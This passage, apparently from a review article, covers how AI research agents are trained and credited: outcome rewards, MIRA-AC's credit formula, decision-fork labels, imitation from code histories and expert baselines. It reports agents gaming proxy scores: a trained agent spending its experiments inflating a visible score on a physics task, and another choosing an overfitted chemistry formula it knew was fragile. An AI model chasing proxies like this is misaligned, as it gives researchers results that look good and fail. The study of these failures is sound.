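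This is unsurprising, because the rubric directly rewards faithful experiments and integrity, not only matching figures. Falck and colleagues also took their examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest. Across all the training tasks, Faraday was only about level with Claude on integrity and faithfulness to the method, but it was ahead on experimental depth, support for the claim and resemblance to the original figure.

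Faraday's training needed no human step labels, but it did rely on a model to judge the steps in hindsight. For the first 490 of 659 training steps, every turn in an attempt got the same credit. After that, the judge also divided the credit among the turns. Suppose an attempt with three turns of equal length did better than average and has an advantage of +0.2. If the judge weights the turns 2, 0.8 and 0.2, they get +0.4, +0.16 and +0.04. The weights change how much each turn counts but not whether it counts for or against, so a careless turn in a good attempt still gets a little credit. When the researchers removed the weights late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 more training steps.

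A reward for replication also tends to favour agents that confirm the paper. Falck and colleagues chose well-regarded papers, which limits the problem, and acknowledge that a larger collection would need judges that recognise when a result doesn't replicate. The same weakness affects their test of innovation. They made two altered versions of each of ten figures, changing the dataset in one and the claim, usually to its opposite, in the other. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 altered tasks. One altered claim was that a correction step in Adam, a standard training algorithm, makes no difference. A well-run experiment might well contradict that claim, so a higher score may not mean better research.

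### How MIRA directs a project

MIRA-AC is a better test of whether good conduct can come from results alone, because in its main version the reward is just a number that a program computes. MIRA is the agent that Samanta and colleagues built around the division between decisions and execution, and MIRA-AC is the version they trained. A project runs as a loop:

1. A curator, which is a language model that stays fixed during training, searches the project's files and selects the evidence that bears on the next decision.
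2. The policy reads this selection, writes out its reasoning, and either issues a work order or stops.
3. A new executor carries out the order, saves its results and leaves a note on what remains unresolved.
4. The loop starts again with fresh contexts, so only the saved files carry over. In the training environments, a project can have up to 20 decisions.

The loop helps even without training. On 30 olympiad-style proof problems, GPT-5.5 averaged 67.1% when it answered directly, but with MIRA it solved all 30 in each of three trials. Much of the gain came from working longer. When the researchers made GPT-5.5 keep writing until it had produced as much text as MIRA, it made up most of the difference.

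The rest of the gap came from four problems, where MIRA more often went back to earlier evidence and tried something else. Samanta and colleagues measure how often agents change direction with strategic inertia, the share of consecutive steps that stay within the same research direction. It was 0.958 for GPT-5.5 answering directly, 0.862 for GPT-5.5 with coding tools, and 0.772 with MIRA. The agents that Lim and colleagues studied changed strategy in about 2% of transitions, which would correspond to an inertia of roughly 0.98, though the two studies count changes differently. Low inertia isn't always good, since an agent can drop a promising direction too soon.

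### Working out the credit for a decision

To train the policy, Samanta and colleagues convert the proxy score of the current formula, graph or program into a quality $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward for decision $t$ is the rise in the best quality so far:

$$r_t = \max(q_0, \dots, q_t) - \max(q_0, \dots, q_{t-1})$$

These rewards add up to the project's total improvement, so the agent can't earn more by padding the project with extra steps.

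Before each decision, the model also forecasts how much more improvement the project will bring. It gives a probability to each of 11 values from 0.0 to 1.0, and the average is the forecast $V_t$. After the project, training moves the forecasts towards what happened. If the forecasting model stays the same throughout a project of $T$ decisions, the estimated advantage $A_t$ is:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{20\,T}$$

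$V$ and $A$ are 0 once the project has ended. In an invented example, a project starts with a quality of 0.40. The agent first runs an experiment to tell two explanations apart, then redesigns its method, then tunes the settings and stops.

| Decision | Best quality afterwards | Reward $r$ | Forecast before $V$ | $\delta$ | Advantage $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two explanations | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
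| Redesign the method | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Tune the settings | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With three decisions, $\lambda$ is 0.983, and the calculation runs backwards from the last decision, tuning, which gets a credit of −0.10. The redesign gets $0.15 + 0.983 \times (-0.10) = 0.05$, and the first experiment gets $0.05 + 0.983 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. The experiment did not improve the score, but it gets the most credit because the project later gained 0.30 when the forecast was 0.20.

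Because $\lambda$ is close to 1, each decision's credit is almost exactly the improvement that followed minus the forecast. Later mistakes can therefore lower the credit for earlier decisions. If the redesign had achieved nothing and the forecasts had been the same, the first experiment would have received a credit of −0.19, even though it would have been just as sensible.

Counting only the best score so far also gives the agent no reward for correcting an inflated score. In the blood-sample project, the leaky model's 78% would have remained the best score after the agent found the leak, so the agent would have earned nothing for the corrected model's 64% or for any later improvement that stayed below 78%.

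The credit applies only to the text of the decision, including its reasoning. That text makes up about a quarter of what the policy and executor write. Training does not change the executor.

### Rewards for success and rewards for progress

Samanta and colleagues trained policies in four environments. In the first, the agent finds a formula that fits some data. In the second, it infers an unknown physical law from simulated experiments. In the third, it tries to improve small neural networks, and in the fourth, it tries to recover a causal graph, a map of which variables affect which. They compared a single reward for success or failure at the end with rewards for proxy progress. They also compared a separate forecasting model with MIRA-AC, where one model both forecasts and decides.

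The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 100 in the final evaluation. For neural networks, it shows how many of 100 matched attempts the trained agent won against the untrained agent, so 50 would mean no difference.

| Training | Formulas | Physical laws | Neural networks | Causal graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 | – | 76 |
| Final success, separate forecaster | 58 | 9 | 43 | 82 |
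| Final success, MIRA-AC | 65 | 6 | 49 | 56 |
| Proxy progress, separate forecaster | 59 | 8 | 53 | 76 |
| Proxy progress, MIRA-AC | 60 | 10 | 58 | 48 |
| Proxy progress, MIRA-AC trained on the first three environments together | 63 | 10 | 55 | 84 |

Neither reward is clearly better, as each came out ahead in four of the eight direct comparisons. Proxy progress did better on neural networks with both designs, and final success did better on causal graphs with both. An older design, which makes a forecast at every word fragment, also did better on causal graphs with the final-success reward, solving 79 compared with 63 with proxy progress.

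The policy in the last row beat the untrained agent in all four environments, which is the paper's main result. Some of these gains are small enough to be luck, such as 10 physical laws instead of 8, or 55 wins out of 100. Each version was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. In the three scientific environments, the training and test projects used the same tasks, so the gains on formulas and physical laws don't show that the policy would do better on new formulas or laws.

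The largest change in the table is a drop. After training on causal graphs with proxy rewards, MIRA-AC solved 48 of them, down from 76. A misleading proxy is an unlikely cause, because here the proxy and the final evaluation both count errors against the same hidden graph. The number also fell, to 56, when the reward was final success. The version in the table with a separate forecaster didn't decline, but the older word-fragment design, which also has a separate forecaster, solved only 63 with proxy rewards. So using one model as both policy and forecaster, or starting the policy from a model trained to forecast, may be only part of the cause. Each version had only one run, so bad luck is also possible.

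The policy trained on the other three environments solved 84 causal graphs without practising decisions on them. This is the best evidence that some of what it learned was general. The causal-graph environment wasn't entirely new to the model, though, because its forecasting had included causal-graph projects.

### Better conduct from results alone

A language model compared 400 pairs of projects, one by this last policy and one by the untrained agent, without being told which was which. The share of projects containing a test to distinguish competing ideas rose from 16.8% for the untrained agent to 28.0% for the trained one. The share in which the agent kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%. Training did not reward either change directly, so this is stronger evidence than Faraday's that training on results can improve how an agent works.

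The improvement was uneven. On neural networks, the agent persisted despite contrary evidence in 26% of projects after training, up from 10% before. When the judge read these projects without their final scores, it preferred the untrained agent's work in 53 pairs and the trained agent's in 45, even though the trained agent won more often. On formulas, the surrounding software made the trained agent continue in 57 projects and the untrained agent in 17, which gave the trained agent more chances to succeed.

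Some failures came from optimizing the proxy score. In one physics task, the trained agent found the force law in its second investigation, then used its remaining experiments to try to raise a visible score. That score rose by 0.006 over six rounds, and the agent scored 0.00085 out of 1 in the final evaluation. The untrained agent used its experiments to check the law and scored 1.

In a chemistry task, the trained agent noted in a work order that its formula relied on the largest value in the data and might not generalise. It then chose a more elaborate formula with the same weakness because the validation error was over 1,000 times smaller. That formula scored 0 in the final evaluation, while the untrained agent's simpler one scored 0.9998. An expert reading the work order could have objected before the final evaluation, when the proxy reward favoured the choice.

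### Labels from two branches

MIRA-AC compares a forecast with what happened. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two directions that agents tried and labels which one worked out better. It calls the point where the directions separate a decision fork, and finds forks in existing records in two ways.

The first uses pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one not. A language model reads both, finds where they diverged, and describes the two directions in neutral terms. The second uses a single attempt in which the agent took one direction, failed, and recovered by taking another. The fork is just before the agent took the direction it later abandoned.

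Several other models then filter the forks. They discard a fork if every model can pick the better direction from the wording alone, or if any model disagrees with the label after reading the whole record. Of 4,657 candidates, 502 passed, 390 from software engineering and 112 from AI research.

Two people reviewed 100 of these forks. After they had seen summaries of what happened, 170 of their 172 clear preferences matched the label. This confirms that the labels fit the records, but it doesn't show that the direction labeled better was the more promising choice at the time. Each label depends on the outcome of one pair of branches, and the two attempts in a pair are only roughly the same before the fork. Surio and colleagues' replays control for luck better because they restart from the same point with the same random draws.

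Many of the choices may have been impossible to get right in advance. Pan and colleagues tested 14 models and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7%. Average accuracy was 62.3% when the record before the choice already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% when only substantial later work could settle the question. Giving two of the models more room to reason made almost no difference.

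A copy of the model received the better direction and wrote reasoning that led to it. A second copy, the student, then learned to reproduce this reasoning from the question alone. On engineering tasks that the student had not trained on, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When each order is scored separately, the untrained model was right 42.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Unusable answers count as wrong, so part of the gain may come from learning to give usable answers.

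Pan and colleagues also tested whether better choices lead to better work. They turned the student's choices into written advice for a separate agent, whose success rate on 41 programming tasks rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Perfect advice would have raised it to 39.0%. But the forks came from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the advice also revealed to the agent which choices would matter and what the options were. The experiment didn't test advice from the untrained model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement. The training also used none of the 112 research forks, so the method remains untested for training research decisions.

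### What a final score hides

*Beyond Final Scores* also scores each of its three sources of failure, using test results and error logs from seven models that made three attempts at each of 36 engineering and AI research tasks. The framing score measures how high the agent's best score climbs and how early. The execution score measures how reliably the agent's changes produce a working, correct result. The feedback control score measures how much of its best score the agent keeps to the end, and how well it recovers from changes that made things worse.

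| Model | Final score | Framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same final score, but GPT-5.5 implements its ideas more reliably, while Gemini is better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks. Rewarding only outcomes would score the two almost alike, although they need different practice. The weak point also depends on the task. Agents had the most trouble finding and implementing improvements when programming graphics processors. In model development, they implemented changes easily but struggled to keep their gains.

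These measures still come from results. An agent that spends its first hours on groundwork would get a low framing score even if the groundwork was wise, because that score depends on how early the test score rises.

A high score can also come from familiar methods. *Beyond Final Scores* used language models to review each model's best solution to each task for new methods. The reviewers found them in only three of the 252 solutions. Most of the strongest solutions adapted or combined established techniques, which is a reasonable way to raise a score.

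A score also doesn't show why a solution works. In a 24-hour project on a type of neural network, MIRA found a design with a lower error than the designs of the two competing agents. MIRA's design included a new component that controls how strongly each layer updates the network's memory. Samanta and colleagues compared the design with and without this component and found a small benefit, but they used only one random seed, so they can't attribute the whole improvement to it.

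An evaluation can also test an agent's explanation. The physics tasks count as solved only if the agent's law predicts new trajectories and a judge accepts its written explanation after comparing it with a hidden reference. The designers can provide that reference because they created the simulated worlds and know their laws. If an agent discovered something new, the judge would have no such reference.

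## Learning from records of what researchers did

Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict each recorded decision from the part of the record before it. With $h_t$ for the record up to decision $t$ and $a_t$ for what the researcher did next, training minimises:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

This loss is small when the policy $\pi$ assigns high probability to the choices the researcher made. It has no term for whether a choice was sensible or how the project ended, so what the model learns depends entirely on the records.

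### What papers leave out

Scientific papers are the most plentiful records of research, but they are poor records of research decisions. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an investor's essay, recounts that the biologist Peter Medawar argued in 1963 that the scientific paper is a fraud because its form misrepresents the thinking that produced it. A paper presents a hypothesis, then results, then a conclusion, even if the researcher settled on the hypothesis last.

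A paper on the blood-sample project would report the 64% model and describe how the agent chose its genes. It probably wouldn't mention the 78% score or the shuffle check that exposed the leak, although running that check was the project's most instructive decision.

Published failures can be uninformative too. The same essay cites a review of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals. Only 30% of the studies discussed statistical power, which readers need to know to interpret a negative result.

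### Turning code histories into decisions

Machine learning researchers often keep their code in Git, a program that records each saved change, called a commit, with its date. Gong and colleagues used these commit histories to build ResearchTrails, a dataset of human research trajectories. They started with papers from four years of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and discarded most of them.

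| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers from NeurIPS 2022–2025 | 15,234 |
| Public code that clearly belongs to the paper | 5,037 |
| Code history that shows the project developing before the paper appeared | 677 |
| At least five decisions backed by the code | 599 |

The final 599 are about 4% of the papers. To pass the third stage, a project needed at least five commits, spread over at least 30 days, before the paper came out. Many projects failed because their public history had too little from that period.

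A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the commits in order and grouped them into decisions. It had to quote the code behind each decision, and the software dropped any decision without a valid quotation. More than half of the commits were unrelated to any research decision.

The result is 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. About half concern experiments, such as adding a dataset or a comparison. Another 39% change the method, and 9% are ablations, which test how much one component or setting matters. Of the decisions, 76.3% were still in effect at the end of the project, 12.1% had been replaced by a later one, and 11.5% had disappeared without a clear replacement.

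These figures probably understate how often researchers changed their minds. The model labelled a decision as retained unless the code showed otherwise, so a failed experiment counts as retained if nobody deleted its script. Ideas that researchers tried but never saved don't appear in the records.

Even so, the histories contain detours that a paper would normally omit. One project tried to speed up language models by combining tokens with similar content. In April 2024 the researchers switched to deleting the most redundant tokens, and five weeks later they went back to combining similar ones. Someone who read only the final method would not know that the researchers had tried deletion.

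### Predicting the next decision

Gong and colleagues tested whether these trajectories help a model suggest what a project should do next. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was given the first one, two or three decisions of a project and predicted the next one. A second model compared the prediction with what the researchers did. It awarded up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and up to 2 for taking the same kind of action, such as replacing or extending that part. Details don't affect the score, so "increase the batch size to 16" and "increase the batch size to 32" are a perfect match.

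Some versions of the predictor also received "skills", which are written instructions that another model, Claude Opus 5, drew from 19 other projects. The scores below are averages over the three lengths of history, on 134 projects that were not used to write the skills.

| Help given to the predictor | Similarity (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Skills from the final papers | 1.33 |
| Skills from trajectories in shuffled order | 1.35 |
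| The two most relevant trajectories | 1.44 |
| Skills from trajectories in the original order | 1.62 |

Skills distilled from trajectories beat skills distilled from final papers by 0.286 points. Shuffling the decisions before distilling the skills removed nearly all of the benefit, so most of the useful information was in the order of the decisions. Skills from papers helped when the predictor had seen only one decision, but when it had seen two or three, its predictions were slightly worse than with no skills. Scores were higher with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, but the advantage of trajectories over papers was about the same, at 0.26 points.

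The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the opening decisions of 125 projects. Imitation raised its score from 1.03 to 1.20. Reinforcement learning, with the similarity score as the reward, then raised it to 1.51. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the reward and these scores, so the model could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. But there was also a clear gain, from 1.33 to 1.64, when the judge was Claude Opus 5, which was not used in training.

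None of these scores is high. To test the judge, Gong and colleagues had a model write decisions that were deliberately different from the real one but in the same broad area. These averaged 2.39, so the best predictions were, on average, less similar to the real decision than the deliberately different ones were.

### Likeness is not quality

The similarity score measures how closely a suggestion resembles what researchers did next, not whether the suggestion was good. If the researchers made a mistake, a prediction of the same mistake gets full marks, and a better idea gets few or none. MIRA-AC's reward, by contrast, came from measured progress on the task.

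The skills illustrate the difference. One rule, for cases where no other applies, is to predict another change of the same kind to the same part of the project, because researchers did this most often. Another is not to predict a comparison with outside work unless one already appears in the record. Both rules could raise the score, but the second would be strange advice for a scientist.

The data may hold something more useful, because many of the patterns that a model extracted from the trajectories involve diagnosing what went wrong rather than trying another method, for example by building a small problem that isolates one possible cause. In two simulated conversations, skills led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest finding out which component was at fault, instead of the remedy it had suggested before. Nobody ran the suggested experiments, so it's unknown whether the advice would have helped.

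ResearchTrails also has a selection bias, because every project in it ended in a paper at a competitive conference. The dataset contains abandoned ideas but no abandoned projects, so a model can't learn from it when to give up on a project.

Missing failures also make it impossible to tell which habits are good. Suppose that 70% of published projects tuned their model before running any sanity check. Whether this was wise depends on the unpublished ones:

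| Unpublished projects that tuned first | Success rate if tuning first | Success rate if checking first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 75% |
| 50% | 58% | 38% |

The table assumes equal numbers of published and unpublished projects and counts publication as success. Both rows have the same published records, so a model that imitates those records would tune first 70% of the time in either case.

### The same action for different reasons

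Code histories show what researchers changed, but seldom why. ResearchTrails drops the outputs of notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) and keeps only basic information about log files, such as their names and sizes. Gong and colleagues told the labelling model never to invent intentions, causes or observations. This helps the labels stay faithful to the record, but a model trained on them gets a list of decisions and almost none of the results that prompted them.

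In the token-merging project, the researchers may have gone back to combining tokens because deletion lowered accuracy, or because they wanted one method for both images and text. The lesson for the next project depends on which reason they had, but the code change would be the same in either case.

In an invented example, researchers try a new component in 100 projects. They keep it in the 40 where it works and drop it in the 60 where it fails. A model trained on both the results and the decisions can learn this rule and match the researchers every time. A model trained only on the decisions learns to drop the component with a probability of 60%, whatever the result, so it matches the researchers in $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%, of cases. Even if it always dropped the component, it would match them in only 60% of cases, and more records without results wouldn't raise that limit.

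Gemini's predictions stopped improving once it had seen three to five earlier decisions. Gong and colleagues take this to mean that the next decision becomes less uncertain as the history grows. Missing results could also partly explain the plateau, since a longer list of decisions doesn't show what the researchers found.

### Small mistakes compound

A model can also fail when trained on complete records of excellent researchers, because the records cover only the situations that those researchers get into. Once the model makes a mistake that they wouldn't have made, it may face a situation that is absent from its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in the worst case the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the length of the task.

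Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model departs from the expert in a situation the expert would reach, and $H$ the number of decisions. If a bad decision costs at most 1, the bound is:

$$\text{extra cost of imitation} \;\le\; \varepsilon H^2$$

A longer project has more chances for a first mistake and more decisions that can go wrong after it, and each effect contributes one factor of $H$. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of error at each decision until its first mistake, and every decision after that is wrong.

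| Decisions | Wrong decisions if mistakes stay isolated | Wrong decisions if the first mistake spoils the rest | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 8 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 32 |

Doubling the length of the project doubles the isolated mistakes but more than triples the compounded ones. In the blood-sample project, a model trained only on careful researchers' records might never have seen a data leak go unnoticed for ten experiments. If it missed the leak once, it would have no training examples of how to recover.

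Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train the model on the expert's own trajectories.
2. Let the model do the task and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
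4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the model, and repeat.

The expert's answers now cover the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in those situations, the bound becomes $u \varepsilon H$, where $u$ is the most damage that one wrong decision can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the 40-decision example, the bound would be 1.6 instead of 32 if $u$ were 2.

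DAgger is a form of process supervision, since an expert responds to the model's own steps. The expert names a better action instead of scoring the one the model took. This is more informative than a score, but it takes more thought, and the expert has to understand the project at each point.

How much it helps to question the expert depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid error that grows quadratically with task length, even if it can question the expert at any time. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a later result that questioning does help when the expert can recover from a mistake with limited loss. Research has both kinds of mistake. An expert can rerun an analysis that had a data leak, but can't restore the last of a tissue sample or make a researcher forget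 the answers to the final test.

Later theory is also more favorable to plain imitation. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), imitation doesn't necessarily need more trajectories for longer tasks if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of possible policies is simple enough to learn from examples. A project that counts only as a success or a failure meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful for research, where the next decision could be almost anything.

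Experiments with software agents suggest that students do drift away from the experts they imitate. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured how much a student's working history differed from that of its expert. The difference dipped slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30, and kept rising after that. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applied the remedy to small programming agents, with student and teacher taking turns within the same attempt and the teacher supplying the right action throughout. The students improved consistently on tasks they hadn't trained on. The teacher was another language model, which can supply the right action thousands of times. A human expert would find that much harder in a research project.

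### What chemists' notebooks showed

Chemists' notebooks record failed reactions as well as successful ones, so these questions came up in chemistry before they came up in work on language models. Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, collected reactions from old notebooks, including many unpublished failures. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which the model's recommendations succeeded more often than the chemists' choices.

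Their model learned to predict from the ingredients and conditions whether a reaction would work, and the researchers used its predictions to choose new reactions. A model trained to imitate the same notebooks would have learned to repeat the failures along with the successes. Failed steps are therefore much more useful for training a model to predict results than for training one to imitate researchers, and learning to predict results requires records of what happened after each choice.

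Several of the same chemists later showed that the notebooks had their own weakness. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined which amines, a family of organic ingredients, chemists had used to make a class of crystals. 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the reported compounds. Unpublished notebooks showed similar habits in the choice of reaction conditions.

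The researchers tested whether the popular choices were better by running 548 reactions with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions. They found no correlation between popularity and success. Models trained on a small set of random reactions made better predictions than models trained on a larger set of reactions that chemists had chosen.

When researchers habitually avoid some options, a model trained to imitate them learns to avoid those options too. A model trained to predict results is harmed less, because it only lacks data on them. Both models would benefit from records in which somebody occasionally chose at random, because random choices give every option a fair share of the data. Theory requires the same coverage for learning from outcomes.

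Most laboratories can rarely spare the resources to choose experiments at random. When a researcher considers five experiments and runs one, only that one produces a result. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An Air Street Press essay gives the example of a laboratory that never uses an expensive kind of microscope because it doesn't own one. A model trained on the laboratory's records would learn that the microscope is rarely the right choice. The essay proposes that funders set aside a small part of a grant for occasionally running the second-best option and recording both the decision and the result.

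Robotic laboratories avoid part of the problem because each experiment takes little of anyone's time. The essay describes a mobile robot in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, using each batch of results to choose the next experiments. It found catalyst mixtures six times more active than the ones it started with. But people chose the goal and the ten quantities the robot could vary, so its records contain no decisions about what to study.

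### Records made by machines

Records of human research are so scarce that some developers train models to imitate AI agents instead. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 invent machine learning projects based on real datasets, and ended up with 555 that ran without errors. GPT-5 then attempted each project up to 256 times. The researchers kept 17,000 of about 34,000 trajectories and trained smaller models to imitate them.

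On MLAgentBench, a set of machine learning tasks, the largest student's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.42. On a second benchmark, the three students improved by 6% to 9%. Scores varied a good deal between repeated evaluations, but the average rose for all three students on both benchmarks.

These trajectories include the error messages, the test results and the model's written reasoning, so a student can learn which evidence led to which action. They also include many attempts at the same problem, which human records almost never do. *Scientist World* (2026), a collection of about 6,400 hours of work by AI research agents, has the same advantage. The average attempt takes 5.4 hours and includes 25 experiments and about four revisions of the original idea. Each attempt is also labeled with how much it improved on a published result. Developers could use such labels for imitation and also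 to assign credit to individual steps based on the outcome.

Cai and colleagues used results only to choose which attempts to imitate, for example by keeping those that beat a baseline. A careless attempt that scored well by luck would pass this filter. They also discarded trajectories over a fixed length so that each would fit in the student's memory, which removed some of the longest projects.

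The students can only learn the decisions that GPT-5 makes. In 195 of the 555 projects, GPT-5 never beat the baseline, so a filter that requires beating it leaves nothing from those projects to imitate. Imitating a model is an efficient way to pass on its existing competence, but it doesn't supply the human judgement that made research records attractive.

### Recording decisions as researchers make them

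Researchers could also create better records on purpose. In a think-aloud protocol, a person says what they are thinking while they work, and someone transcribes it. This captures reasons before the result is known, but it is slow, and talking may change how the person works. A screen recording takes no effort from the researcher and shows what they looked at before each choice, but someone has to turn hours of video into a list of decisions and guess the reasons for them.

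Much of the reasoning in laboratory science happens in conversation. Alasdair Russell, who leads a genome editing group at Cambridge, has begun logging his group's spoken and written exchanges, according to Air Street Press. Each idea becomes a point on a graph. The point branches when a meeting produces two plausible experiments and goes dark when people stop pursuing the idea.

A written decision record takes less space. The essay suggests fields much like the ones below, which describe the rescaling decision in the blood-sample project.

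| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence so far | Rescaling raised accuracy from 64% to 66% on one split of the patients |
| Options | Accept the rescaling, repeat the comparison, or drop it |
| Expectation | The gain is probably noise |
| Cost | 10 of the 15 runs left |
| Choice and reason | Repeat on five fresh splits, because one split can vary by three points |
| Result | An average gain of 0.2 points |
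| Change of view | Rescaling isn't worth pursuing |

The researcher has to fill in the first five rows before running the experiment, or hindsight will bias them. A model trained on such records could learn from both the evidence and the rejected options. An expert could also judge the choice later without seeing the last two rows. But once people know that others will score the record, they may start writing to suit the scorers, and honest notes may become a formality.

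Scientists have other reasons to keep such records. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. The article, published in *PLOS Biology* in December, proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. Five research projects at Berkeley already keep a similar record with a tool called TRACE. It logs whether a person or an AI proposed each approach, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether it was accepted, revised or rejected (UC OSPO Network, *who did the thinking*).

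Researchers who work through an AI coding tool automatically create a detailed log of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on such logs from the company's own staff. Anthropic picked 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, showed AI models only the work up to that point, and asked them what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher chose. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time for the November 2025 model and 64% of the time for the April 2026 model.

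At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Neither set is a fair sample of research decisions, so the figures don't show who has better judgement overall. A model trained to copy all of these choices would learn the 129 detours as readily as the 127 strong moves. If the log also records how each session ended, a developer can tell the two apart.

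Reasons are harder to record accurately than choices, especially when an AI took part in the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work through a dataset with an AI agent. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

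Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions correctly. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In a decision record written after the analysis, the result of a coin flip would have looked like an expert's considered judgement. Writing the record earlier might not have helped if the agent had already persuaded the analyst. The record therefore also needs to show who suggested each option first, as TRACE does. Otherwise, a developer who trains a model on records of human research may be training it partly on an earlier model's preferences.

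## How accurate expert judgements of research steps are, and what they cost

Developers can avoid the gaps in old research records by paying experts to judge an agent's decisions. These judgements are worth paying for if experts are right often enough before anyone knows the results, and if the judgements cost less than running the experiments. No study seems to have measured how accurately experts label a research agent's steps. The closest evidence comes from experts who directed projects, compared research proposals or searched agents' records for mistakes.

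### Experts and models directing the same projects

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The person or model being tested acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, which implements the experiment, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder is not told whether the Researcher is human.

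The eight tasks come from AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 120 hours overall and 40 hours on one H100, a graphics processor used to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

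The main measure is the compute multiplier. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needed to reach that score}}{\text{GPU-hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

The weaker attempt counts as having used its whole budget, here 40 hours. If the expert finishes with 0.80, and the model passes 0.80 after 16 hours and finishes with 0.85, the multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. If the model instead finishes with 0.75, which the expert had reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

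The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

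The comparison was demanding for the models because it compared the average of a model's six attempts at each task with the best human attempt. A typical expert hired to label steps would probably do worse than that best attempt. Training Opus 5.5 to choose what an expert would approve of could therefore make it worse at tasks like these.

Another experiment also suggests that expert direction adds little where progress is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in a model, and measured progress on public benchmarks. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and giving the agents human ideas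 to start from didn't improve their results.

### Where experts still have an advantage

A model with a high overall score can still be weak at one kind of decision. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts they reviewed, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much scores vary between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The careful and hasty attempts in the blood-sample project differed in the same way, so even a model that beats the experts overall could still learn this skill from expert labels.

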